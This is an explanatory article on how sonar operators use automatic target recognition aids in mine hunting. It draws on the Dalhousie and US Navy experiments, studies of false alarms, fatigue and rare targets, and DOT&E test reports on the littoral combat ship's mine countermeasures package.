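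At the 12% setting, the hit rate H is 0.78 and the false alarm rate F is 0.12. These give a z(H) of 0.772 and a z(F) of −1.175, so d′ is 1.95 and the bias is +0.20. At the 24% setting, H is 0.90 and F is 0.24, which gives a d′ of 1.99 and a bias of −0.29. Knocton and colleagues give d′ as 2.00 for both. The aid separates mines from clutter equally well at both settings, but it is biased against marking at the 12% setting (positive bias) and toward marking at the 24% setting (negative bias).

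### What the students gained from the aid

The students judged 70% of images correctly in the first unaided block and 84% in the second. They were evidently still learning during the first block, so Knocton and colleagues mainly compare the aided blocks with the second unaided block. With the aid, the students judged 81% of images correctly at the 12% setting and 82% at the 24% setting.

That is a poor result for the aid, because two judges of this quality should do better together. An unbiased person who is right 84% of the time has a d′ of about 2, roughly the same as the software. Suppose that such a person's mistakes are unrelated to the aid's, and put the average mine-free image at 0 on the evidence scale and the average mine at 2. When mines appear in half the images, the best cut-off for someone working alone is 1. A mark from the aid multiplies the odds of a mine by H/F, and the absence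 of a mark multiplies them by (1 − H)/(1 − F). If m is that multiplier, the best cut-off becomes

c = d′/2 − ln(m)/d′

| | 12% setting | 24% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a mine after a mark | × 6.5 | × 3.75 |
| Best cut-off after a mark | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Odds of a mine after no mark | × 0.25 | × 0.13 |
| Best cut-off after no mark | 1.69 | 2.01 |
| Accuracy of person and aid together | 90% | 90% |

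An ideal user would therefore reach 90% at either setting. At the looser setting, that user would need more evidence to accept a mark, and also more evidence to overrule the aid when it marked nothing. The gain would be smaller if the user and the aid made some of the same mistakes, but anyone could still have scored about 84% by ignoring the rectangles.

The evidence against the looser 24% setting is weaker than the evidence against the aid as a whole. Students' sensitivity and confidence in their own ability were both significantly lower with the 24% setting than in the second unaided block, but neither drop was significant with the 12% setting. However, the two aided blocks did not differ significantly from each other, and average accuracy was a point higher at the 24% setting. Knocton and colleagues advise designers to be cautious about high false alarm rates, and suggest that less confident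 students may have relied on the aid instead of examining the images. The aided blocks were also twice as long as the unaided ones, which left more time for attention to slip. The setting did not affect how long students spent on each image.

Response bias changed with the setting only among students who did not know the false alarm rate. They answered "mine" more readily when the aid marked more objects, while the bias of students who knew the rate hardly changed. Knocton and colleagues call the shift undesirable because half the images contained a mine at both settings. The ideal user in the table supports this view, since that person's overall bias would stay within about 0.03 of zero at both settings. The bias of someone who simply copied the rectangles would go from +0.20 to −0.29. Knowing the rate seems to have made students copy less, but it did not significantly improve their sensitivity.

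### The cry-wolf effect

Knocton and colleagues had expected the opposite problem. People who keep hearing false alarms may begin to ignore even correct ones, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces the effect to safety engineering. Designers set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few dangerous events as possible, so most alarms are false, and operators who have lost trust respond more slowly and less often.

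None of this appeared in the Dalhousie experiment. Trust scores were about the same at both settings, and the students who did not know the rate said "mine" more often with the aid that raised more false alarms. But the effect had little chance to develop. At least 79% of the aid's marks were correct, and each aided block lasted only 100 images. The students also received no feedback, so they could recognise a false alarm only by seeing that the rectangle held no mine.

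The single figure for response bias also combines two behaviours. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) separates compliance, how a person responds to an alarm, from reliance, how the person responds when there is none. An operator who has stopped believing the marks may still treat an unmarked image as safe. The difference between the operator's cut-offs with and without an alarm measures how much weight the operator gives the system.

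Knocton and colleagues report one bias for each whole block, so the shift they found need not mean that students believed the marks more. The aid marks 45 images at the 12% setting and 57 at the 24% setting. A student who answers "mine" on 90% of marked images and 20% of unmarked ones would therefore answer "mine" about 52 times at the 12% setting and 60 times at the 24% setting, while treating marks the same way in both.

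Results from other fields are mixed. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, some simulator studies found that drivers comply less with collision warnings that produce more false alarms, while others found similar compliance at different false alarm rates. In the paper's own second experiment, people ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low.

### Ten mines in ten thousand images

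At sea, almost all marks are false, so the positive predictive value (the share of marks that are mines) is far lower than at Dalhousie, where it was 87% (39/45) at the 12% setting and 79% (45/57) at the 24% setting. The example here assumes that the same aid examines 10,000 images, 10 of which contain a mine, and that the operator again spends ten seconds on each marked image. The number of mines is invented, but the number of images is realistic. *Lessons learned from the DSTO sonar ATR challenge* (Fawcett and Connors, 2013) describes an Australian-sponsored test of ATR programs that supplied about 11,000 images.

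| | 12% setting | 24% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines marked, of 10 | 7.8 | 9 |
| Non-mines marked | 1,199 | 2,398 |
| Share of marks that are mines | 1 in 155 | 1 in 267 |
| Operator's time | 3.4 hours | 6.7 hours |
| Images the aid judges correctly | 88% | 76% |

The aid's d′ is still about 2, and a mark still multiplies the odds of a mine by 6.5 or 3.75, but the odds before a mark are now 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1. Accuracy now differs between the two settings, and it is a useless measure here because software that never marked anything would be right on 99.9% of the images.

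In the experiment, each extra mine detected came with one extra false alarm. Here it comes with about 1,000, which take nearly three hours to view. That may well be acceptable if the operator can reject the clutter, but an operator with a d′ of 2 and a neutral cut-off would accept about 16% of it. The 1,199 additional false alarms would then leave about 190 more objects for a vehicle or diver to inspect, in return for one more mine. A stricter operator would send fewer objects for inspection but would also reject some of the mines.

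The cry-wolf effect could eliminate the benefit of a looser threshold. Suppose the operator accepts 84% of marked mines at the 12% setting and so finds 6.6 of the 10. To find more at the 24% setting, the operator must accept at least 73% of marked mines. If 266 false marks for every real one lower acceptance to 70%, the operator does twice the work and finds only 6.3 mines. People also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, even without false alarms. The Dalhousie experiment cannot show whether acceptance would fall that far, because its students found a mine in every second image.

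### Novices and professionals

Knocton and colleagues expect trained sonar operators to notice the aid's errors faster than students, who can mistake a false alarm for a mine. Experts should therefore reject more of its false alarms, but they might also lose trust in it sooner if they keep finding errors.

Evidence from doctors suggests that false alarms matter to professionals too. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* covers about 3,000 patients whose doctors searched the bowel for precancerous growths with one of two software aids or with neither. Both aids had marked every growth when tested alone, but only the one with the lower false positive rate, 0.6%, significantly improved the doctors' detection. False alarms probably explain the difference, though the two products may differ in other ways.

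An aid with many errors can still help if people can easily check its marks. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched for a letter T among Ls, and boxes drawn by a mock machine-learning system improved their performance even when only half the boxes were correct. The T was hard to find, but anyone who looked inside a box could tell whether it was there. On sonar, a marked rock may still look like a mine after careful inspection. This difference probably explains much of the contrast with the Dalhousie experiment, where students shown a mark still had to judge whether the object was a mine.

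### Telling operators the error rate

Students who knew the false alarm rate trusted the aid more. The effect was small, accounting for about 6% of the variation in trust. If knowing the rate had no effect, a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in 25.

The number itself may not have been responsible. Students also heard that the commander had chosen the setting, which may have made false alarms seem like a consequence of a deliberate choice rather than a fault. The stated rate was misleading too. Students heard that false alarms would occur on 24% or 12% of the trials, but those were percentages of the mine-free images, so a block of 100 images had 12 or 6 false alarms. In the script as printed in the article, the high setting goes with "fewer" mines detected, when the aid actually detected more, though this may be a printing error.

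Experiments at the University of Warwick show that telling people how well detection software performs can impair their decisions. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, asked more than 600 people without medical training to look for cancers in 200 mammograms, 12 of which (6%) contained one. The software placed boxes on 47 of the 188 healthy images, a false alarm rate of 25%, and correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, depending on the group. Only some groups knew that percentage in advance.

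Those who knew it raised more false alarms overall, had lower sensitivity and a lower positive predictive value, and missed just as many cancers. Kunar and colleagues suggest that openness made people trust the boxes too much. But false alarms rose only with the 33% and 67% aids, not with the best one, where overtrust should have been strongest. The groups who knew they had a poor aid did about as well as people with no aid. It seems at least as likely that they had stopped using it. Kunar and colleagues also raise this possibility, but they could not check it because they did not measure trust.

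If so, the disclosed number misled them. With the 33% aid, 8 of the 55 images with a box contained a cancer somewhere, against 4 of the 145 without one. Even this aid was useful for choosing which images to examine longer, which the 33% figure didn't show. The figure for the best aid could mislead in the opposite direction. Someone told that it highlighted 83% of cancers might assume that 83% of its boxes were right, when only 10 of 58 (17%) were.

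A warning in words can reduce errors if it is blunt enough. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that telling people the boxes could cause them to miss a cancer if used incorrectly made no difference compared with praising the boxes. In a second experiment, they said that the boxes were often wrong and told people to ignore them. People then raised fewer false alarms on wrongly marked images and missed fewer cancers outside a misplaced box, without missing more of those that the software had marked correctly. When cancers appeared in only 10% of images, the blunt warning still reduced false alarms but not misses.

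The comparison group in the second experiment was told to use the boxes, so some of the difference may come from that encouragement rather than from the warning. A navy could hardly adopt the warning's wording, because it would be telling operators to disregard software it had paid for.

Warnings may work partly by making people look for errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were warned reported noticing mistakes in an AI system's advice, compared with 81.6% of those who were not. The two groups' estimates of how often the system was wrong (24.4% and 20.5%) did not differ significantly.

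The Dalhousie laboratory is still studying trust in military AI. Dalhousie University's *Building the human‑AI teams that will defend Canada’s sovereignty together* (2026) describes Cognitive Shadow, a program from the defence company Thales that learns how people make decisions and supports them in real time. Its error rate would be harder to state than an ordinary detector's, because the rate could depend on whose decisions the program learned from.

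For mine detection, Knocton and colleagues propose testing whether operators do better when they know the positive predictive value. This is the probability that a given mark is a mine, which is what an operator has to judge. But it depends on how many mines are present, which nobody knows before the search. At the 24% setting, one mark in 27 is a mine if 100 of the 10,000 images contain one, and one in about 2,700 if only one image does. A navy could give operators that range, along with hit and false alarm rates measured on dummy mines over a similar seabed.

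## Reviewing machine marks through 24 hours awake: the US Navy experiment of 2025

The Dalhousie students were new to sonar and judged only a few hundred images. A naval operator may begin reviewing sonar recordings after a long day on the water with the vehicles that made them. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested how trained operators handle ATR marks when tired, in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*. At the Naval Health Research Center in San Diego, 41 active-duty personnel formally trained in the task searched seabed recordings four times in about 24 hours. The researchers analysed data from only 36 of them because they could not confirm that the other five had stayed awake throughout.

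### The task and the four sessions

The sonar data came from practice missions and showed sand, ripples, rocks, wrecks and fish traps. The researchers inserted ten artificial targets into each recording. Five were of the primary type, which they told the operator to prioritize, and five were of two other types. For security reasons, the researchers do not describe the targets.

The operator scrolled through the recording, drew a box around anything suspicious, chose its type from a list and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In three of the four sessions, ATR software also drew a dashed circle around each object it classified as a primary target. The operator accepted or rejected each circle and could still box objects the software had not circled.

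The software missed some targets and marked some harmless objects, at rates that stayed the same between sessions and were meant to match those of systems in service. Smith and colleagues withhold both rates, also for security reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the software's threshold was or whether the operators did better than the software alone.

The sessions began at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., and 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day, and each could last up to three hours. The operators went without naps, caffeine, nicotine or alcohol. Each did one session without ATR, either the first or the second, when people are normally alert. Wristbands recorded their movements, from which a model of sleep calculated an alertness score out of 100. The average was 83 before the first session, 87 before the second, 69 before the third and 58 before the last. Scores below 70 indicate a high risk of errors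 from fatigue.

| | No ATR, alert | ATR, alert | ATR, after midnight | ATR, next morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken (minutes) | 89 | 103 | 84 | 73 |
| Primary targets found | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| False alarm rate | 80.2% | 82.1% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Correct marks rejected | – | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| False marks accepted | – | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Match between confidence and correctness | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
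| Trust in the ATR (1 to 7) | – | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |

### Steady detection

The ATR made no measurable difference to how many targets alert operators found. Operators using it found about the same share of targets at every hour. Smith and colleagues compared two hypotheses using Bayes factors, and "no change in the hit rate" predicted the data about 11 times better than "some change".

A small decline could still have gone undetected. Each recording had five primary targets, so one miss lowered an operator's hit rate by 20 percentage points. Hit rates varied so much between operators that each session's average is uncertain by about eight or nine points either way. A fall from 79% to 74% would matter to a navy but would be hard to detect in 36 people.

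The high false alarm rates, 70% to 80%, are not comparable with the Dalhousie figures. Smith and colleagues divided false alarms by the sum of false alarms and correct rejections, and counted only two things as correct rejections: labelling one of the other targets correctly and, when the ATR was on, rejecting a false mark. Operators got no credit for scrolling past rocks without boxing them. This also explains much of the low sensitivity scores, which were between 0.55 and 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

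This scoring also makes it hard to compare the sessions with and without ATR. Suppose an operator working without it labels four of the other targets correctly and raises 16 false alarms, a rate of 16/20, or 80%. If the operator raises the same 16 false alarms with the ATR on and also rejects six false marks, the rate falls to 16/26, or 62%. The measured rates for alert operators were nearly equal, so these operators may have raised more false alarms with the ATR than without it. The paper does not give the counts needed to check this.

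Operators rejected about one correct mark in five and accepted about one false mark in four. Neither figure changed clearly as they tired.

### Confidence and the choice of what to inspect

On a real mission, the confidence rating helps decide which vehicle or diver checks a contact. Navy instructors count a rating given without justification as an error, according to Schrom, Sparks and colleagues (2025) in *Attention Control Predicts Operational Errors in Expeditionary Robotics Warfare Operators*.

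Smith and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated correct calls from false alarms, using the chance that a randomly chosen correct call had a higher rating than a randomly chosen false alarm, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 would mean that the ratings did no better than chance. The value fell from 0.75 when the operators were alert to 0.70 the next morning, a fifth of the distance to 0.5.

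The fall came from the false alarms. Confidence in correct calls stayed at roughly 3.6 out of 5, while average confidence in false alarms rose from 2.11 to 2.46. An invented set of 20 false alarms with nearly the same averages shows what this could mean for a commander.

| Confidence rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert operator | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.10 |
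| After 24 hours awake | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2.45 |

Each operator raised 20 false alarms, but a commander who inspects every contact rated 3 or higher would send vehicles to six harmless objects using the alert operator's ratings and nine using the tired operator's. Inspecting only contacts rated 4 or higher would reduce these numbers to three and four, but would also skip every real mine rated 3. The commander's cut-off is therefore another threshold, and it works less well when the operator is tired.

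The evidence for this decline is only moderate, with a Bayes factor of about 3. The evidence that trust fell is stronger, at about 31. After each session with ATR, the operators filled in a 12-item questionnaire, and the researchers averaged the answers about qualities such as reliability and integrity into a trust score. A separate distrust score, based on items such as suspicion and deceptiveness, did not change.

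Operators who trusted the ATR less still accepted its marks about as often as before. Under the cry-wolf effect, they would have begun to dismiss the marks. A questionnaire alone would therefore have been a poor guide to how operators used them.

Tiredness may not explain either decline, because every operator did the two sessions while tired last. By the final morning, they had seen many more false marks than at the start, which could lower even a rested person's trust. In their discussion, Smith and colleagues favour fatigue because the operators did not report feeling more familiar with the ATR, but a person can notice more errors without feeling more familiar with the system. They conclude more cautiously that fatigue, use of the ATR or both reduced trust.

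### Whether the ATR prevented a decline

The experiment cannot show whether the ATR kept the hit rate steady as operators tired, because nobody worked without the ATR while tired. If unaided operators had also found 78% of the targets on the second morning, the ATR would have prevented no decline.

Smith and colleagues make the same point and think the ATR was probably not responsible. In an earlier experiment their group reported in 2023, operators kept up their performance on the same simulated task through a similar period awake without ATR. They credit the operators' expertise and growing practice at the search. Few outsiders can check the comparison, since Schrom and colleagues list the 2023 report as having restricted distribution.

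Practice could also have hidden a real effect of fatigue. Operators who did the unaided search in the first session took 105 minutes on average, while those who did it in the second took 73. Among operators using the ATR, the false alarm rate was 87% in the first session and 77% in the second. People were evidently improving quickly, so practice may have helped them find about as many extra targets as fatigue made them miss. The shorter times on the second morning are also ambiguous, because the operators may have become more efficient or simply wanted to finish.

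Smith and colleagues explain that the operators were available only during a short training period, which ruled out a second night with the same people. The researchers could have switched off the ATR for half the group in the last session without another night. But with 18 people in each half and five primary targets per person, only a difference of about 17 percentage points or more would have been clearly detectable. More targets per recording would have helped, but would have made the search less realistic.

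Other Navy studies of fatigue have had mixed results. In *Subjective and Objective Indicators of Fatigue as Predictors of Performance*, Nastasi, Diaz and colleagues gave 35 people from a submarine base a simulated 60-minute sonar watch and asked them to sort 60 vessels into two types. Those who reported more sleep the night before were more accurate, though this is a correlation based on self-reports. The difference between the tasks may also matter. Each vessel stayed on the screen for 80 seconds, so a lapse of attention could mean missing it permanently, while an operator reviewing a recording can stop, rest and scroll back.

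The effects of fatigue are harder to isolate in the field. *Effects of Fatigue on Operational Performance in Navy Expeditionary Robotics Operators* (2024) followed four platoons through a five-day exercise. The two platoons that instructors rated most competent had slept worse and were less alert than the others. One of them made nine errors and the other made two.

Schrom and colleagues looked for a more stable trait in 65 operators from six platoons. Platoons that scored higher on three-minute tests of attention made fewer errors in post-mission analysis, with a correlation of −0.81. This result depends on only three errors across the six platoons. The researchers could not tell who had made each error, so they assigned it to everyone in the platoon who was awake at the time. When they allowed for differences between platoons, attention no longer significantly predicted an operator's errors.

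### Missing what is rare

Every recording in the San Diego experiment contained ten targets, about one for every seven to ten minutes of searching. Smith and colleagues say that real operators often go through whole recordings without encountering a threat. The difference matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

In the best-known experiment on this, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half the images, 16% when they appeared in a tenth and 30% when they appeared in one image in a hundred. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes evidence for two explanations. When targets are rare, people give up on each image sooner, and they need to be surer before they report a target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout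 and colleagues, 2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of images and concluded that drifting attention was the main cause.

Training does not remove the effect. Kunar reports that trained mammogram readers missed 30% of the known cancers that researchers slipped into their normal work. Airport screeners are susceptible too, and according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, most attempts to reduce the effect have had little success. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks. The 79% hit rate came from recordings that always contain targets, so it is probably too optimistic for a search at sea.

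ATR can help here if the operator reviews only the marked contacts, because mines are less rare among them. Lowering the threshold reduces this benefit. In the earlier example of 10 mines in 10,000 images, one in 155 marks was a mine at the stricter setting, compared with one in 267 at the looser one.

A rough calculation suggests how large this effect could be. The miss rate of Wolfe's participants rose by 14 percentage points when prevalence fell tenfold, from 10% to 1%. If the same trend continued below 1%, an operator would miss about 33% of the marked mines at the stricter setting and 36% at the looser one. The search would find 5.2 of the 10 mines at the stricter setting and 5.8 at the looser one. If the operator missed the same share at both settings, the looser one would find 6.1. Lowering the threshold would still help, but the operator's response to rarity would remove more than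 a third of the gain.

### Stopping after the first find

Mines are often laid in groups, so finding one is a reason to look harder nearby. But radiologists have worried for decades about "satisfaction of search", in which people stop searching once they have found something. Smith and colleagues raise the same concern about ATR, because an operator who sees a mark may assume the software has found everything.

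Stopping early explains only part of why people miss second targets. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews the evidence. In one study, radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one, and in an eye-tracking experiment, people rarely stopped searching right after finding the first target. But people who searched for less time after the first find missed more second targets, even after the researchers allowed for differences in general attentiveness.

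A second explanation is that finding one target prepares people to look for more like it. In a simulated baggage search, searchers missed fewer second targets when both targets were alike. A crew that has just found several cylinders might therefore be slower to notice a cone. The instruction to look mainly for one type of target could have a similar effect, although Smith and colleagues do not report how many of the other targets their operators missed.

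The first target found also takes up attention and memory. People are especially likely to miss a second target if their eyes reach it 0.2 to 0.5 seconds after the first, or if it lies among clutter. Removing the first target from the display after people had found it reduced these misses. Sonar review software could let operators hide contacts they have already judged, whereas in San Diego the accepted circles turned green.

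Some of the reported effect may come from the way it is calculated. According to *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020), the usual calculation is biased and can produce an effect where none exists. Suppose people always find an easy target and find a hard one half the time, so that they find 75% of targets shown singly. When both appear together, people usually find the easy one first, which leaves the hard one. They then find only 50% of second targets, even though the first find has not affected them. When Becker and colleagues applied a corrected method to two of their own data sets, the effect was no longer significant.

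A sonar recording also differs from a single X-ray because the operator has to keep scrolling to the end, whatever they find. The San Diego recordings could show whether operators missed more targets just after finding one, but the paper does not report that comparison.

### Mines without a mark

An operator who relies too heavily on ATR can miss a mine because the software did not mark it. In Kunar's earlier experiments with mammograms, correct marks helped people find cancers, but misses rose sharply when the software marked the wrong place or nothing. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* discusses one possible reason, that a false mark leads people to stop searching early. Marks may also narrow attention. The thesis *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* found that helpful marks impaired the search for unmarked targets.

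Smith and colleagues do not report results separately for marked and unmarked targets, but their averages allow a rough check for overreliance on the marks. Alert operators accepted 78.3% of the correct marks they saw and found 79.4% of all primary targets. A marked target counted as found only if the operator accepted the mark, so alert operators must have found unmarked targets at least as often as marked ones. This is some evidence that they did not rely too heavily on the marks.

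By the next morning, the operators were accepting 80.6% of correct marks and finding 78.3% of all primary targets. If the software marked four of each person's five primary targets, the operators could have found as few as 69% of the unmarked ones. But there would have been only 36 unmarked targets, one per person, which is too few to show whether tired operators had begun to depend on the marks.

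Averages can also hide overreliance in a few people. In *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality*, only some participants relied too much on the support they received. A navy would want to identify such operators, since each recording may have only one reviewer.

One remedy is to show the marks later. Kunar trained novices to search mammograms, a tenth of which contained a cancer. The software correctly marked 60% of the cancers, marked the wrong place for 20% and left 20% unmarked. When people searched each image before seeing the marks, they missed fewer cancers overall than when the marks appeared immediately, without raising more false alarms. Making the marks optional worked less well because people asked for them in only 34% of cases. However, another team's eye-tracking study found that people looked at less of the image when they knew that marks would follow.

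How much overreliance costs depends on the software's threshold. Suppose an operator finds 80% of mines without ATR. With it, the operator finds 90% of the marked mines but only 50% of the unmarked ones. If the software marks a share p of the mines, the operator finds

0.9p + 0.5(1 − p)

of them. This exceeds 80% only if p is above 75%. At the stricter Dalhousie setting, where the software marked 78% of the mines, the operator would find 81%, hardly more than without help. At the looser setting, where it marked 90%, the operator would find 86%. An operator who depends on the marks therefore gains more from a lower threshold than one who searches the whole image with equal care, provided that the extra false marks do not change how the operator judges the real ones.

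A navy that knows its software's hit rate could make this calculation for its own operators. It would need to insert into ordinary recordings test mines that the software misses, and count how many the operators find at the start and at the end of a long shift.

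## From sonar recording to confirmed mine on the littoral combat ship

The San Diego operators were done with a contact once they accepted a mark or drew a box. A warship's crew must then find the object again, identify it and destroy it, and at any of these steps they can lose a mine or spend hours on a rock. The US Navy now does this work in the Middle East with its mine countermeasures mission package. The package is a set of uncrewed boats, sonars and helicopter equipment aboard Independence-class littoral combat ships, which are fast aluminium warships with small crews.

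Most of the public evidence on the package comes from the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office judges weapons independently of the services that buy them. DOT&E publishes a report for each fiscal year, which ends in September.

### The route of a contact

The ship's crew lowers an uncrewed boat into the water with a crane, and the boat tows the AN/AQS-20C sonar along planned tracks. According to DOT&E's *AN/AQS-20X Minehunting Sonar and Tow Vehicle (all variants)*, one remote operator uses the boat's radar and cameras to steer it around obstacles, while another receives the sonar's status and some sonar information. NAVSEA, the command that develops the Navy's ships and their equipment, says the sonar has four arrays: two scan to the sides, one covers the gap between them and one scans ahead. This lets the sonar search for bottom and moored mines at the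 same time.

After the boat returns, operators review the recording with help from software. NAVSEA's *Navy tests variable depth sonar's hydrodynamic behavior in tow* (2016) attributes detection and classification in the earlier AQS-20A to signal processing and computer algorithms as well as the sonars. But in the procedure that DOT&E described in fiscal 2016, operators mark the contacts that look like mines, and the crew visits those again.

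If the contact is in open water above the seabed, the crew sends the sonar back to see whether the contact is still there, since a fish will probably have gone. If the contact is on the bottom, the crew sends the sonar back with a camera, and an operator decides from the pictures whether the object is a mine. On the AQS-20A, the camera replaced one of the sonars that searched for moored mines, so an identification pass could not search the open water as thoroughly.

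The crew of an MH-60S helicopter carries out the last step with the Airborne Mine Neutralization System (AMNS). They lower a launcher into the sea and release a neutraliser, a small underwater vehicle connected to the helicopter by an optical fibre. The operator uses the vehicle to identify the object and, if it is a mine, to destroy it.

| Step | What the equipment does | What a person decides |
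|---|---|---|
| Search | Tows the sonar and records echoes | Whether to redirect the boat |
| Review | Helps to detect and classify objects | Which contacts are mine-like |
| Contact list | Merges marks at nearby positions | Which contacts need another visit |
| Second visit | Repeats the sonar search or takes pictures | Whether the contact has persisted or is a mine |
| Neutralisation | Carries a charge to the contact | Whether to destroy it |

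A person therefore has several chances to reject a false alarm, but a mine that nobody marks in the review is not revisited unless a later search finds it.

### How false alarms slow the search

In 2006, DOT&E told the Navy to set a limit on false classification density, its term for false alarm density. By fiscal 2011 a limit was in place, and neither the AQS-20A nor the helicopter-borne laser could meet it.

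| DOT&E report | AQS-20A: false classifications | AQS-20A: depth errors | Laser: false classifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOT&E, 2011 | Over the limit in some modes | Over the limit in some modes | Over the limit |
| DOT&E, 2012 | Over the limit in two of three search modes | Over the limit in all modes | Over the limit (preliminary) |
| DOT&E, 2013 | – | – | Over the limit |
| DOT&E, 2014 | Over the limit in all modes | Over the limit in all modes | – |
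| DOT&E, 2015 | Within the limit only after extra passes, in some conditions | Over the limit | Within the limit only after extra passes, in good conditions |

The tests in 2011 and 2014 differed, so the sonar may not have got worse between them. DOT&E gives neither the densities nor the limits in these reports, so outsiders cannot tell how far the sonar exceeded its limit.

The Navy had also set the sonar and its tow vehicle a required search rate. In fiscal 2014, DOT&E pointed out that this requirement put no limit on false alarms and left out the time for planning, travel, operators' review and follow-up visits. By that measure, a lower threshold cost nothing. A more useful measure includes the follow-up:

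area cleared per hour = 1 / (n/R + f × t)

Here R is the area the sonar covers per hour in one pass, n is the number of passes, f is the number of false contacts left per square kilometre, and t is the number of hours it takes to check each one. The table ignores the time spent on real mines and uses invented figures, with R at one square kilometre per hour and t at half an hour.

| Passes | False contacts left per km² | Area cleared in 10 hours |
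|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 km² |
| 1 | 10 | 1.7 km² |
| 2 | 2 | 3.3 km² |
| 2 | 8 | 1.7 km² |

A second pass doubles the area cleared if it removes eight of ten false contacts, but gives the crew no benefit if it removes only two.

The Navy adopted this kind of repeated search, with software that compares the passes to "prune out" false classifications. According to DOT&E, the method brought the density within the limit in some conditions but made little difference in others that the Navy could expect in service. Even where it worked, the ship could not search as fast as the Navy had predicted, because the Navy had assumed one pass would be enough.

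Pruning can also remove a mine that the sonar detects on only one pass, and it does not remove rocks, because they stay in place.

Changing the threshold would not have solved the AQS-20A's problems. In fiscal 2014, the sonar also had trouble meeting its detection and classification requirement in shallow water. A year later, it had still not shown that it could meet the requirement in one pass against stealthy bottom mines, mines moored close to the bottom in deep water, or some moored mines near the surface. Lowering the threshold to catch more of these mines would have produced more false classifications, and the sonar already produced too many.

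### Errors in depth and position

A sonar works out an object's depth from its distance and the angle of the returning echo. At 100 metres, a two-degree error in a nearly horizontal angle puts the object about 3.5 metres too high or too low. That may be enough to make a mine floating just above the seabed look like an object lying on it.

Fleet operators often made this mistake in shallow water during tests in late 2013, according to DOT&E, and it can make the mine harder to find again. Under the procedure described above, the crew might send a camera to look for an object on the bottom and photograph empty sand. An operator who took that for a false alarm would dismiss a mine the sonar had found.

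Sideways errors cause similar problems. The AQS-20A swung to one side instead of following directly behind its tow vehicle, which affected the mine positions it reported. NAVSEA announced in 2016 that tests in a towing tank had improved the Navy's ability to pinpoint mines.

### Mines that dropped off the list

In late 2014, the Navy tried the whole sequence aboard USS Independence. The fleet operators could not complete it realistically without help from testers who knew where the targets were. The sonar had detected some mines on the first pass, but the operators failed to relay those detections to the helicopter. The software for managing contacts also broke down late in the test, so operators had to match contacts between passes by hand.

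DOT&E warned that large numbers of contacts slow this matching and increase the chance of dropping a real mine from the list. False alarms can therefore cause misses even when every operator judges every image correctly. For example, if lowering the threshold raised the share of mines marked from 85% to 90%, but the longer list reduced the share of those mines that reach the helicopter from 98% to 90%, the crew would deal with 81% of the mines instead of 83%.

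The opposite mistake appeared in the next test, from April to August 2015. The contact software sometimes failed to merge several marks on the same mine into one, so the helicopter made further attack runs on mines it had already neutralised. As with the matching of old and new surveys, the result depends on the matching distance. The helicopter goes back to the same mine if the distance is too short, but two mines close together may become a single entry if it is too long.

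By this stage, each extra contact requires at least one neutraliser launch, and often more. During the 2015 test, the helicopter crews launched 107 practice neutralisers against 66 targets. DOT&E found in fiscal 2016 that on average only 65% of neutralisers worked as designed, against a requirement of 85%, so it took about 1.5 launches to get one working neutraliser to a contact. The helicopter and its equipment suffered a serious failure about once every seven launches.

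With those averages, sending the helicopter 200 contacts, about as many mine-like objects as US forces found in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, would take about 308 launches and cause about 44 serious failures. Sending it 50 contacts would take 77 launches and cause about 11. This is a strong reason to reject false alarms during the review, where each one takes the operator seconds rather than a helicopter run.

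### The laser for mines near the surface

The Airborne Laser Mine Detection System (ALMDS) searches for moored and floating mines near the surface. An MH-60S helicopter carries it in a pod and does not need to hover. The pod sends pulses of laser light into the water, and the system uses the helicopter's forward movement to build a three-dimensional image from the reflections, as Microwaves & RF's *U.S. Navy's ALMDS Achieves Initial Operational Capability* (2017) explains. Light travels about 22 centimetres through water in a billionth of a second. When the pod points straight down, light from a mine 5 metres deep therefore reaches it about 44 billionths of a second after the reflection from the surface.

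The equipment and its operator together detect and classify the objects in the image. If there are too many false classifications, the crew searches the area again. The crew cannot use AMNS to destroy a mine near the surface, because safety locks prevent its neutraliser from firing where the explosion could damage the helicopter. A team of explosives specialists from another unit has to deal with these mines. According to DOT&E, most of the mines the Navy expected in some likely scenarios are too close to the surface for AMNS. The Navy is developing another neutraliser, Barracuda, for launch from the uncrewed boat.

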